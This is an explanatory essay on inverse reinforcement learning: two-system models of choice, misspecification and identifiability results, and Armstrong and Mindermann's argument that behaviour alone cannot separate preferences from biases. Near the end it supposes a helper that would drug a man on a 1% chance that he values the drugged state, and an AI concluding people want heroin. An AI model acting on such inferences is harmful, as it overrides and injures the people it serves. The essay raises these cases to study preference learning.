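Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, models a dieter who chooses between a doughnut and a kale smoothie. The model has a fast, automatic system 1 and a slow, deliberate system 2, each with its own reward function. System 1's reward is 1 for the doughnut and 0 for the smoothie, while system 2's is −1 for the doughnut and 1 for the smoothie. The systems also differ in how heavily they discount the future, but both look ahead, so this division does not match the one between planning, habit and Pavlovian control.

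System 2 can override system 1, but at a cost. The cost is proportional to how much reward system 1 misses, and the parameter ψ sets how high it is:

total for an action = system 2's reward − ψ × (system 1's reward from its favourite action − system 1's reward from this action)

If the dieter is about to eat, the doughnut has a total of −1 and the kale has a total of 1 − ψ. She chooses the kale if ψ is at most 2. If she is ordering today for tomorrow, each system multiplies its rewards by its own discount factor. The doughnut's total is then −γ₂ and the kale's is γ₂ − ψγ₁, where γ₁ and γ₂ are the discount factors of systems 1 and 2. She orders the kale if ψ is at most 2 × γ₂/γ₁. With the discount factors that Peysakhovich used in his simulations, 0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2, this limit is 3.3. Anyone with a ψ between 2 and 3.3 therefore changes her mind. The totals for a ψ of 3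 are:

| When she will eat | Doughnut | Kale | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | −1 | 1 − 3 = −2 | Doughnut |
| Tomorrow | −0.99 | 0.99 − 3 × 0.6 = −0.81 | Kale |

No single pair of rewards for eating the doughnut and eating the kale can produce this reversal if the person discounts by a constant factor per day. Waiting a day would multiply both rewards by the same number, so the larger would stay larger.

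The reversal requires the two discount factors to be different. If they were equal, both limits would be 2 and the dieter would never change her mind. She would behave exactly like someone with one reward function that assigned −1 + ψ to the doughnut and 1 to the kale. With a ψ of 3, an observer would conclude that doughnuts are worth 2 to her and kale 1. The observer could predict her choices perfectly from those values without learning that part of her would rather not eat the doughnut.

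A reversal does not prove two reward functions, either, because one reward function can produce it if the person discounts hyperbolically, so that the first day of waiting matters more than later ones. Suppose a reward t days away is worth its full amount divided by 1 + t. A doughnut gives 4 when she eats it, and kale gives 7 in better health a day later. If she eats now, the doughnut is worth 4 and the kale 7/2 = 3.5, so she prefers the doughnut. If she plans today what to eat tomorrow, the doughnut is worth 4/2 = 2 and the kale 7/3 ≈ 2.3, so she prefers the kale. Shubatt and Yang (2024) offer a third explanation. In their theory, people make more mistakes when options involve sharper trade-offs, because such options are harder to compare, and these mistakes can look like hyperbolic discounting.

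Peysakhovich prefers a two-system model partly because hyperbolic discounting gives a person different preferences on different days, and somebody has to decide which day's preferences count. His model avoids choosing between days, but it still makes a judgement about whose preferences count, because it assumes that system 2's reward is the person's true one.

### What ordinary IRL makes of the dieter

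To see what IRL would infer, Peysakhovich simulated dieters on a grid with a doughnut in one square and a kale smoothie in another. He used the same discount factors and set ψ to 5, high enough that a dieter next to the doughnut eats it. At that distance, the doughnut contributes 5 × 1 through system 1 and −1 through system 2, a total of 4. Five steps further away, it contributes 5 × 0.6⁵ = 0.39 and −0.95, a total of −0.56. A dieter who starts far enough away therefore heads for the kale and takes a detour around the doughnut.

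The width of the detour depends on how the model calculates the cost of control. The "naive" version calculates the cost at each step as if system 1 will be in control from then on, so every step near the doughnut has a high cost and the dieter stays far from it. The "sophisticated" version takes into account that system 2 will stay in control later, so the dieter passes much closer.

Peysakhovich recorded 50 walks from every possible starting square and supplied the algorithms with the true discount factors, so a shortage of data could not explain any errors. Dieters who started near the doughnut ate it, so ordinary IRL, which assumes one reward function, had to infer that both kinds of dieter like doughnuts. An assistant that relied on this result would offer a dieter a doughnut rather than nothing, which would leave her worse off by system 2's reward.

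The corrected algorithm fits two reward functions. It assumes that a control cost combines the two systems and that the discount factors are known. When it also assumed the right version of the control cost, it correctly inferred that only system 1 has a positive reward for doughnuts. When it assumed the wrong version, the sophisticated model put the preferences of naive dieters in the right order, but the naive model got the preferences of sophisticated dieters wrong, just as ordinary IRL had.

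The test favoured the algorithm, because the simulated dieters decided exactly as it assumed except in how their system 1 anticipated the future. If a mistake about that can be enough to bring back the original error, the algorithm could easily make the same error with a real person whose habits and reflexes do not fit the model at all. The detour is still useful evidence for an observer who considers the possibility of a conflict, because someone who simply liked doughnuts would have no reason to walk around one.

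### Different measures of the same options

*Contingency Management and Deliberative Decision-Making Processes* distinguishes two main ways to measure value. In a test of willingness to pay, an agent decides whether to bear a cost for a single option. In a test of revealed preference, it chooses among several options. If each option had one value, both methods should rank the options in the same way. The paper reports that in experiments on rats, monkeys and humans, the two methods give different and often incompatible results.

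Suppose Ruth takes a pastry when pastries and soup are both on the counter, but would queue for ten minutes to get soup and only five to get a pastry. If she finds a minute of queueing equally unpleasant in either queue, her choice and her queueing times imply opposite rankings of the two foods. A reward function fitted to her choices would therefore wrongly predict that she would queue longer for a pastry.

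Ranking outcomes by what an animal approaches can give yet another order. Pigeons that peck at a light when pecking makes them lose their food would seem, by this measure, to value the light more than the food.

In *The Computational Complexity of Valuation and Motivational Forces in Decision-Making Processes*, Redish, Schultheiss and Carter interpret the methods as accessing different decision systems, each of which processes information differently. If they are right, fitting one reward function to a mixture of purchases, choices and reflexes averages the results of several calculations.

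However, the measures might disagree for other reasons. Shubatt and Yang's theory also explains reversals between choosing and valuing by the difficulty of comparison, without separate systems. Hascher, Desai and Krajbich (2021), in *Incentivized and non-incentivized liking ratings outperform willingness-to-pay in predicting choice*, found that people's ratings of how much they liked things predicted their choices better than the prices they were prepared to pay. Perhaps people find it hard to put a price on a snack. *Economic value in the Brain* warns that different methods may measure different concepts, such as pleasure, worth and willingness to make an effort, all called "subjective value".

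*Testing cognitive models of decision-making* argues that starlings assign a value to each option when they meet it on its own, and that a later choice between options expresses a preference they already have. This account also challenges the idea that an animal works out a new value for each kind of test.

The disagreement between measures is therefore good evidence that a fitted reward function depends on the kind of behaviour it is fitted to, but weaker evidence that separate systems are responsible. A more direct test would be to change something that affects only one system, for example by devaluing an outcome after long training, and see whether only one ranking changes.

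### How wrong can the assumed decision process be?

Ordinary IRL misread the dieter because it inferred her reward under a wrong assumption about how she decides, an error called misspecification. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which wrong assumptions distort the inferred reward. They represent an assumption about how someone decides as a function from reward functions to policies. One such function produces the person's behaviour. The observer assumes another and looks for a reward function that would produce the same behaviour under it. They consider the case of unlimited data, so any remaining error comes from the observer's assumption or from several reward functions fitting equally well.

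They use two standards for whether an inferred reward is good enough. The weaker one requires it to have the same optimal policies as the true reward. The stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward does.

If an observer assumes that people are perfectly optimal, any departure from optimality can lead to a wrong answer under either standard. The noisy-rational rule meets the weaker standard as long as the person takes every action some of the time and takes the best action most often, even if her mistakes don't follow the exponential formula. It meets the stricter standard only if β is the only thing the observer gets wrong.

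A wrong β does little harm because it only rescales the reward, which leaves the order of policies unchanged (*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). This requires β to be the same everywhere. Someone who chooses carefully at the pharmacy and carelessly at the bakery has no single β, so the stricter guarantee does not apply to her.

For people with several systems, the weaker standard is more informative. If a habit or a Pavlovian response only occasionally leads someone to choose a worse action, a model with one reward function can still be used to infer what would be best for her. The inference fails when another system determines her choice more often than not. A participant who presses 62% of the time for an image that signals a reward for not pressing does not take the best action most often, so the observer would conclude that pressing is better.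 Many of the young people whom Moutoussis and colleagues tested were in her position.

### Small errors and large ones

Both standards require an exact match, so a slightly wrong observer fails them just as a badly wrong one does. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measured the distance between two reward functions. A distance of 0 means the functions rank all policies in the same order, 1 means they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 means they are roughly unrelated. The distance also sets an upper limit on regret, the reward someone loses by following a policy that suits the wrong function.

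An assumed decision process is ε-robust to the true one if the inferred reward is never further than ε from the true reward. The definition also requires that the inferred reward be within ε when the assumption is correct, that the assumption allow for any behaviour the person might show, and that the assumed and true processes differ.

By this definition, a small bias in behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose someone chooses tea 51% of the time and coffee 49% of the time. With β = 1, tea is worth 0.04 more. If a slight bias shifts her choices by two percentage points, coffee appears to be worth 0.04 more instead. Skalse and Abate prove that the noisy-rational rule has this weakness, as does any other rule under which behaviour changes smoothly with reward. She is nearly indifferent, so she loses little if we give her coffee. The distance does not reflect this,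 because it measures her loss relative to the most she could have gained or lost. Requiring rewards to be large does not solve the problem, since much of their size can come from rewards that cancel out.

A slightly wrong discount factor is more worrying. Suppose Ruth discounts by 0.9 per day and the observer assumes 0.89. Her trip to the pharmacy is worth 8 and the bakery 4, so the observer looks for rewards that give the same values. One possibility is −1 for the walk and 10.1 for the medicine, which is almost exactly right. Another is 898 for the walk and −1,000 for the medicine, since 898 − 0.89 × 1,000 = 8. The second pair fits her behaviour just as well at the assumed discount factor. But at her true discount factor, the trip would be worth 898 − 0.9 × 1,000 = −2, so anyone who used those rewards to advise her would send her to the bakery.

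Skalse and Abate prove that rewards like these exist in any environment where actions make a difference. However close the assumed discount factor is to the true one, no guarantee better than a distance of 0.5 is possible, which is very weak. They show the same for a mistake about where actions lead. The vending machines illustrate a large mistake of this kind. If an engineer swaps the contents of the two machines and a hungry man keeps pressing A out of habit, he will get water. An observer who assumes the man knows about the swap will conclude that he wanted water.

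These results are limited because they describe the worst case. It is implausible that Ruth gets 898 from walking to a pharmacy and loses 1,000 by taking her medicine, and an observer who considered only more plausible rewards would avoid the problem in this example. The 2022 paper also shows that a mistake about discounting may do no harm if only one transition in the environment carries any reward. But the rewards the observer considers must include the true one. An observer who assumes that only medicine matters will leave Ruth's dislike of the walk out of the model.

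### When better models give better rewards

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, although they also begin with a worst case. For any task with continuous actions, such as steering, they can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the observer assumes but whose reward the observer gets badly wrong. They do this by changing the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the observer happened to record, a coincidence they consider unlikely in practice.

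Hong and colleagues then prove that, under certain conditions, the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the error in the model of the person. The main condition, log-concavity, means roughly that if raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further must not make that action more likely again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. Many simulated biases seem to satisfy this condition, although a simple navigation problem in their paper does not.

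The bound on the model's error can be very loose. For a person with the wrong discount factor, it depends on the number of actions, the largest possible reward and both discount factors. With two actions, rewards up to 10 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, as in Ruth's case, the bound is about 36. On the same measure and with β = 1, the actual difference between her choices and those the observer would predict from her true rewards is less than 0.001. The theorem implies that improving the model tightens the bound, but it gives little indication of how accurate a given model will be.

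The experiments are more encouraging. Hong and colleagues had 10 people play Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. People tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed skilled piloting could infer the wrong location for the pad. The error in the inferred location shrank as the researchers moved the assumed policy closer to the players' actual policy, and there was no sign that a small error in the assumed policy could cause a large error in the inferred goal.

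In this experiment, though, the only unknown was the position of the pad, so the observer could not infer a huge reward for one step and a huge penalty for the next. Skalse and Abate object that the theorem assumes a single best-fitting reward, which real problems rarely have, and that it measures error by the numerical difference between rewards. Two rewards can be numerically close and still lead to opposite policies, as in the tea and coffee example.

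The two sets of results are compatible. Improving the model of a person helps when the observer already knows most of what the reward function looks like, but it isn't guaranteed to help when almost any function is allowed. Someone who wants to find out what a person cares about is closer to the second situation. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adds that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would settle many of the main questions in cognitive science. Some misspecification will always remain, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

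### What mistakes can reveal

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) show in *Human irrationality* that departures from optimal choice, so far described here as a problem for the observer, can also give the observer information, provided that the observer understands them.

Suppose the pharmacy is worth either 1 more or 4 more than the bakery to Ruth. If she were an optimal agent, she would go to the pharmacy every time in both cases, so we could not tell them apart by watching her. If she follows the noisy-rational rule with β = 1, she goes 73% of the time in the first case and 98% in the second, so how often she mistakenly goes to the bakery shows how much the medicine matters to her. Chan and colleagues prove that in some situations noisy-rational behaviour reveals everything about the reward while optimal behaviour reveals nothing.

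A Pavlovian bias can help in the same way. For an image that rewards holding back, an optimal participant who had learned the odds would hold back every time, however much she wanted to win. With the settings used earlier, the biased participant presses 69% of the time if a win is worth 2 to her, 62% if it is worth 5 and 50% if it is worth 10. An observer who knew the strength of her bias could therefore infer the value of a win from her error rate.

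Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and overestimating one's control over chance events. They used 20 randomly generated environments with 64 possible reward functions in each. The simulated observer knew exactly how each person made decisions. Given enough data, the observer could identify the reward function better from an irrational person's behaviour than from a perfectly rational person's, for at least one setting of seven of the eight irrationalities. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses.

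They also simulated drivers merging into traffic, with four possible reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way whatever their reward function, so watching them supplied only 0.3% of the information needed to identify it. Watching drivers who planned three steps ahead supplied about half. Those who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake the car in front, which the seven-step planners never did.

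The benefit disappears if the observer misunderstands the mistakes. When Chan and colleagues had the observer treat biased people as noisily rational, the results were sometimes worse than if the observer had ignored the behaviour. In one example, a person walks to a nearby reward because she cannot plan far enough ahead to consider a distant one. The observer assumes that she has compared the two, and wrongly concludes that the distant one is not much better.

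Even a rough idea of the bias was often enough to avoid this. An observer who knew that people were short-sighted, but not how short-sighted, usually did much better than one who assumed noisy rationality. This also held when the observer had the wrong formula for short-sightedness. But the observer needed a precise model to learn more from an irrational person than from a rational one.

These were all simulated people, each with one reward function and one bias. The behaviour of someone with several systems might be even more informative, as the dieter's detour suggests, but the observer would have to know which system produced each action.

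### Letting the reward or the person change

Some newer methods drop the assumption of a single fixed reward. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, divide a record of behaviour into segments and fit a separate reward function to each kind of segment. In tests on simulated agents and on mice exploring a labyrinth, their method predicted behaviour better than an earlier one in which the reward changes gradually, which suggests that the mice switched abruptly between goals. In the simulations, the new method did better even when both were limited to one reward function, so part of the improvement there had another cause.

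The method assumes that within each segment the animal is noisily optimal for its current reward. Applied to the man at the vending machines, it would probably infer that he wants chocolate downstairs and water upstairs. In fact he wants water on both floors, but a different system controls his behaviour on each. Better prediction is therefore not enough to show whether an animal has switched goals or switched from planning to habit.

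Another approach is to keep one reward and let the person's policy change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier attempts to allow for human errors assume a fixed policy, and it tries to infer the reward of someone who is still learning. This matters even for a simple habit. The man presses A five times after his chocolates before he switches to B. An observer who gave his first ten presses equal weight would count five for chocolate and five for water, and conclude that he likes them equally. An observer who knew that he was learning would give more weight to the later presses.

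Researchers can also avoid choosing a decision process in advance. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a system on examples of behaviour paired with the reward behind it, so the system learns from data how the two are connected, whatever form the errors take. This works for simulated agents, because the programmer chose their rewards, but such examples are much harder to get for people. Chan and colleagues had considered asking volunteers for pairs of behaviour and reward, but realised they could not check the rewards without first assuming which biases had affected the volunteers' behaviour and answers.

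## Can behaviour alone separate what a person values from how the person decides?

An observer who misunderstands how a person decides can misjudge what the person wants. The observer could try to infer both from the same behaviour, which Skalse describes as learning the reward and the behavioural model together from a single stream of data. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot separate the two, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation. However long the observer watched the man at the vending machines, the data would not establish that he prefers water and presses machine A out of habit.

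Some ambiguity also remains when the observer knows exactly how a person decides, but it is much milder.

### When the observer knows how a person decides

Suppose an observer knows that Ruth is an optimal agent. Each choice she makes then rules out some reward functions, because the action she takes must be worth at least as much as every alternative. Ng and Russell expressed this condition as a set of linear inequalities. Usually, infinitely many reward functions satisfy all the inequalities and therefore fit her behaviour.

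Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call part of this ambiguity representational, because it comes only from the choice of units. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Someone who wanted to help Ruth would do the same thing with either set. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) adds two conditions. For a noisy-rational person, multiplying the rewards leaves behaviour unchanged only if β changes to compensate. Adding a constant leaves behaviour unchanged only if the person cannot affect how long the task lasts. Someone who gets a reward of −0.5 from each round of a game will quit, but if we add 1 to the reward for every round, she will keep playing.

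The rest of the ambiguity is experimental, meaning the observer has seen too few situations. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also care about a square y, but less. Moving the walls can show which is true. If the agent has a discount factor of 0.8 and goes to y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11, then y must be worth at least 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21 times as much as x.

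Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter with complete control over where actions lead can remove this kind of ambiguity quickly. She finds the best and worst states by offering choices between pairs. For every other state, she then lets the agent either stay there or take a gamble that leads to the best or the worst state. If the agent stays when the gamble has a 50% chance of the best state, but gambles when the chance is 75%, the state's reward lies between 0.5 and 0.75 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Each further gamble halves the range, and one environment can test all the states at once. About 24 environments would be enough to estimate the rewards of 100 states to within 0.001.

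A reward function that makes all states equally good fits any behaviour, so no experiment can rule it out. Behaviour therefore cannot prove that an agent cares about anything. Amin and Singh set this case aside.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that, for a noisy-rational person with a known β, an observer can assign any value to each state, and exactly one reward function will then produce both those values and the observed behaviour. If Ruth's evening has 50 states with 3 actions in each, her reward function consists of 150 numbers. Her policy supplies only 100 independent numbers, because the three probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so 50 remain free. Watching more of the same evenings will not help, because the data have the same distribution under all these reward functions (*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part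 II*, 2026).

Watching her act with a second discount factor, or in a sufficiently different environment, identifies her rewards up to a constant. For example, at a discount factor of 0.9, the pharmacy is worth 8 whether the rewards are −1 for the walk and 10 for the medicine, or 8 for the walk and 0 for the medicine. At a discount factor of 0.5, it is worth 4 with the first pair of rewards and still 8 with the second. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) extends this kind of analysis to other sources of data, such as people's comparisons between two courses of events.

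All these results require the observer to know how the person decides, and an observer who knows less can infer less. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, if the observer assumes only that the person learns well enough for her average losses to shrink towards zero, then the person's behaviour in general reveals only which action she prefers in each state.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, need no formula for people's mistakes and don't require anyone they learn from to be optimal. But the observer must assume a limit on how much reward each person loses. For the man at the vending machines, a limit of 3 per choice would allow water to be worth up to 3 more than the chocolate he takes, which includes the true rewards of 4 for water and 1 for chocolate. A limit of 1 would exclude them. The observer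 cannot learn which limit to assume by watching him press buttons.

### Every reward fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann ask what behaviour reveals without any such assumption. They suppose that an observer fully knows the environment and the person's policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. The observer would learn nothing more by watching the person, because they can already predict every action.

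They then represent the person as a planner and a reward function. A planner is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it contains all the person's foresight, habits, biases and mistakes. A perfectly rational planner returns an optimal policy for whatever reward function it receives. Another planner might return a policy of planning in unfamiliar places and repeating old actions in familiar ones. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the observed policy if the planner returns that policy when given that reward function. (The policies are deterministic, but a state can include the person's whole history.)

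The theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner is compatible with both. The proof uses a planner that returns the observed policy whatever reward function it receives. The observer therefore cannot rule out any reward function, and can rule out a planner only if no reward function would make it produce the policy.

The planner in this proof is implausible, but more realistic planners cause the same problem. Suppose the man's habit never fades, so that when he is full he always takes chocolate from machine A downstairs and water from the new machine upstairs. He may prefer water and take chocolate downstairs out of habit, or he may prefer chocolate and take water upstairs because unfamiliar machines confuse him.

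Suppose the observer starts by thinking the two preferences equally likely, and is 95% sure that the person makes his mistakes at familiar machines. After seeing his choices, the observer should be 95% sure that he prefers water. An observer who started only 5% sure that he makes his mistakes at familiar machines should end up 5% sure that he prefers water. More observations would change neither figure, because both explanations predict his choices equally well. The observer's conclusion about what he wants therefore depends on what the observer already believed about how he decides.

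Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions. The problem is worse than either kind of ambiguity that Amin and Singh describe. Observing the person in more environments cannot remove it, because the observer already knows what the person would do in all of them. The competing reward functions also differ in much more than their units.

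### What a helper could lose

A theorem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) limits how well anyone can help the man by seeking a safe compromise between the possible reward functions. The paper is about artificial agents whose reward signal may be faulty, such as a household robot that registers the maximum reward in the shower because water has short-circuited its sensor. If any signal could be wrong in any way, the robot cannot tell whether showers are as good as they seem or whether it should be baking cakes instead.

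The proof pairs each reward function with its opposite. Suppose a helper must bring the man either chocolate or water. Under one reward function, chocolate is worth 1 and water is worth −1, and the opposite function swaps these values. The most a helper can lose is 2, by bringing the wrong item. If the helper brings chocolate with probability q, the expected loss is 2 × (1 − q) under the first reward function and 2 × q under its opposite. These losses add up to 2 for any q, so at least one of them is 1 or more.

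The same reasoning applies to longer tasks, because reversing the reward function only changes the sign of each policy's total reward. No helper can therefore guarantee a regret below half the maximum. In this example, tossing a coin achieves that limit, and studying the man's behaviour cannot improve the guarantee. The theorem describes the worst case, so a helper with good reason to think one reward function more likely can expect to do better, but behaviour alone cannot provide that reason.

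A NeurIPS 2018 reviewer objected that Armstrong and Mindermann's submission presented this result as new. The version published at the conference credits the result to Everitt and colleagues, and its main contribution is an argument about simplicity.

### Does simplicity help?

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. This principle seems like it should exclude a planner that merely reproduces a person's every action.

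Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. A million sevens in a row have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a million random digits have high complexity because the program has to contain the digits. The complexity of a planner and a reward function together is the length of the shortest program that outputs both.

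They describe three "degenerate" pairs that are compatible with any policy:

- The indifferent planner returns the observed policy for any reward function. Its partner is a reward of 0 for everything.
- The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Its partner is a reward of 1 for whatever action the person takes in each state, and 0 for all others.
- The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Its partner is a reward of −1 for whatever action the person takes, and 0 for all others.

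All three degenerate pairs are almost as simple as any compatible pair can be. Suppose the shortest program that produces a compatible pair is 1,000,000 bits long. We can extend this program to apply the pair's planner to its reward function, which gives the policy, and then convert the policy into the indifferent planner or one of the two reward functions. These steps are simple, so suppose they add at most 100 bits. Each degenerate pair then needs at most 1,000,100 bits, compared with 1,000,000 for the simplest compatible pair.

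The result depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible planner and reward function, while every other pair needs an enormous program. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if turning a pair into any of the degenerate pairs, or reversing the signs of its planner and reward function, never adds more than c to the complexity. In the example above, c is 100. They prove that in a c-reasonable language, the degenerate pairs are within c of the minimum complexity. We have to judge by intuition how small c must be for a language to count as reasonable, but ordinary languages need only a short loop to find the action with the highest reward.

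A pair within c bits of the simplest can still be far less probable. An extra 100 bits makes a program of 1,000,000 bits only 0.01% longer, but a standard way of turning simplicity into probability halves the probability for every extra bit, so a pair that needs 100 more bits would be 2¹⁰⁰ times less probable. The NeurIPS reviewer made a related complaint about the submitted version, which set no upper limit on the constant, although the number of pairs that might be simpler than the degenerate ones grows exponentially with it. The proof therefore shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest, but not that Occam's razor would select them.

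### Five explanations of the same choices

The table below applies the degenerate pairs to the man at the vending machines. It also includes the sensible explanation and a version of it with both signs reversed. The last column shows what a helper who accepted each explanation would do, if they could bring him chocolate or water on either floor.

| How he decides | What he wants | What the helper would do |
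|---|---|---|
| He plans at new machines and follows habit at familiar ones | Water is worth 4 and chocolate 1 | Bring him water on both floors |
| He acts as he does whatever he wants | Everything is worth 0 | Anything, or nothing |
| He takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Whatever he does is worth 1, and anything else 0 | Let him carry on exactly as he is |
| He takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Whatever he does is worth −1, and anything else 0 | Stop him, and steer him to water downstairs and chocolate upstairs |
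| He reverses the sign of every reward, then plans at new machines and follows habit at familiar ones | Water is worth −4 and chocolate −1 | Bring him chocolate on both floors, or neither item if that is an option |

All five explanations predict chocolate downstairs and water upstairs, and they also agree about every other situation he could be in.

If he tells the helper that he would rather have water, that statement is also behaviour, so his policy already includes it. If everything he does is worth 1, then saying "I'd rather have water" is worth 1 too. If he reverses the sign of every reward before acting, he may do the same before speaking. To treat his words as evidence of what he wants, the helper has to assume that people usually try to tell the truth about their wants, which is an assumption about how they decide.

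A helper would probably dismiss most of these explanations as absurd. Mistakes are more likely when both the planner and the reward function look plausible. In a discussion of the essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a commenter imagines an AI system that watches someone drink coffee every day. It might conclude that the person would prefer not to drink so much but can't wake up without it. It might also conclude that people want heroin and are making a mistake by never trying it, since someone who tried it would probably want more.

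The ambiguity becomes more dangerous if the helper can change how the man behaves. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a complete policy includes what a person would do under propaganda, drugs or brain surgery. Suppose a drug would make the man devote himself to something very easy to provide, such as tap water. His behaviour would fit the obvious interpretation, that the drug stops him from pursuing what he wants, but it would also fit a reward function that had always favoured tap water once he was drugged.

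A helper that gives the second interpretation a probability of 1% might still drug him. Suppose he would get a total reward of 10 without the drug under either interpretation. With the drug, he would get 5 under the obvious interpretation and 1,000 under the second. The expected total with the drug is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 14.95, more than the 10 he would get without it.

### Reversing both signs

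We can reverse both signs for any planner, not only in the vending machine example. We define a reversed planner that changes the sign of every reward it receives and then does what the original planner would do with the changed rewards. If we also reverse the reward function, the two changes cancel and the policy stays the same. In a c-reasonable language, reversing both adds at most c to the complexity of the explanation.

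The proof applies to any compatible pair, including the sensible one, however complex it is. The reversed pair needs two extra minus signs if we write the original program to maximise rewards, but the sensible pair needs them if we write the program to minimise costs. Simplicity therefore gives us no good reason to conclude that a person pursues what he wants rather than consistently pursuing the opposite, although a helper would treat him in opposite ways in the two cases.

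### Taking running time into account

The greedy pair has a short program, but it may be slow. To find the action with the highest reward, the greedy planner has to check every action, and each check runs the whole policy to see whether the person would take that action. With ten actions, a single choice requires running the policy ten times. A measure that penalised slow programs as well as long ones might therefore exclude this pair.

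Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures, one that adds the running time to the length of the program and one that adds the logarithm of the running time. Neither excludes the indifferent planner, which never uses the reward function and so takes about as long to run as the policy. The greedy and anti-greedy planners can also be fast if they are allowed to read the program that computes the reward, because they can then detect the policy it contains and run that policy once. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch the proof of this.

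Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function does not work either. A reward of 0 for everything is as simple as a reward function can be, and the greedy planner is about as simple as a planner can be. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it might still allow a mixture, such as the indifferent planner downstairs and the greedy planner upstairs. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest, but do not prove, that similar tricks would defeat many other measures.

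### Is the sensible explanation more complex?

Occam's razor favours a degenerate pair over the reasonable one only if the reasonable pair is more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is, but they call this a conjecture. A pair is reasonable, in their sense, if it agrees with human judgements about what is rational. They cannot prove anything about the complexity of such a pair without a formal definition of "reasonable", which would probably solve the original problem.

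Their main argument is that human biases are detailed, and a sensible planner has to include that detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. A sensible planner has to specify how strong this effect is for each person and product, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The sensible pair also determines how far the person falls short of the best action in every state. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail, because the person never falls short under the indifferent and greedy pairs, and falls short by 1 at every step under the anti-greedy pair.

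The essay *Preferences and biases, the information argument* argues that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than the person's complete policy, so we cannot deduce them from the policy alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that judgements about rationality vary too much between people to follow from behaviour alone. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational response to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If judges would decompose the same policy differently, choosing one decomposition requires information about the judge. People have also studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to separate preferences from mistakes.

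The argument from disagreement is weaker than it looks, because picking one of many options can take little information. Choosing one of 1,000 sensible pairs takes about 10 bits, far less than the 100-bit margin in the earlier example. Disagreement would matter much more if it extended to thousands of separate actions, since 1,000 independent judgements, each about whether a particular action was a mistake, would take 1,000 bits.

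The NeurIPS reviewer who complained about the constant also thought at first the paper had not justified this conjecture, but found the explanation convincing after reading the authors' response. Another reviewer objected that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without any experiments on people.

### Would the argument defeat physics too?

One objection is that the same reasoning would discredit Occam's razor in physics, where the razor seems to work. A physical theory can also have two parts, the initial conditions of the universe and the laws that determine what happens next. We can easily invent degenerate theories that fit every event in history. In one, the universe starts out empty and a single law lists every later event. In another, the initial conditions already contain all of history and the laws do nothing. We could build either from the true theory with a little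 extra code, just as we can build the degenerate pairs from the sensible one.

The arguments for the conjecture also seem to apply to physics, yet few people would conclude that favouring simplicity leads physicists to degenerate theories. The true laws and initial conditions are complicated, and physicists have not yet found a complete theory. The true theory also contains more information than the history of the universe, because it implies what would have happened if things had started differently.

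The objection identifies a gap in the argument. A degenerate pair must include a way to produce the policy. Suppose the shortest program that produces the man's policy applies a sensible planner to a sensible reward function. The degenerate pairs would then be that program with something added, and the sensible pair could be the simplest. This is consistent with everything Armstrong and Mindermann prove. If the sensible pair were extremely complex, the policy would be too.

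*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contains one reply, which compares general relativity with a theory in which invisible angels push particles exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could distinguish the two theories, but the choice between them doesn't matter in practice, because an engineer would make the same predictions with either. The choice between explanations of a person's behaviour does matter. All five explanations of the man's choices make the same predictions, but they imply different ways to help him.

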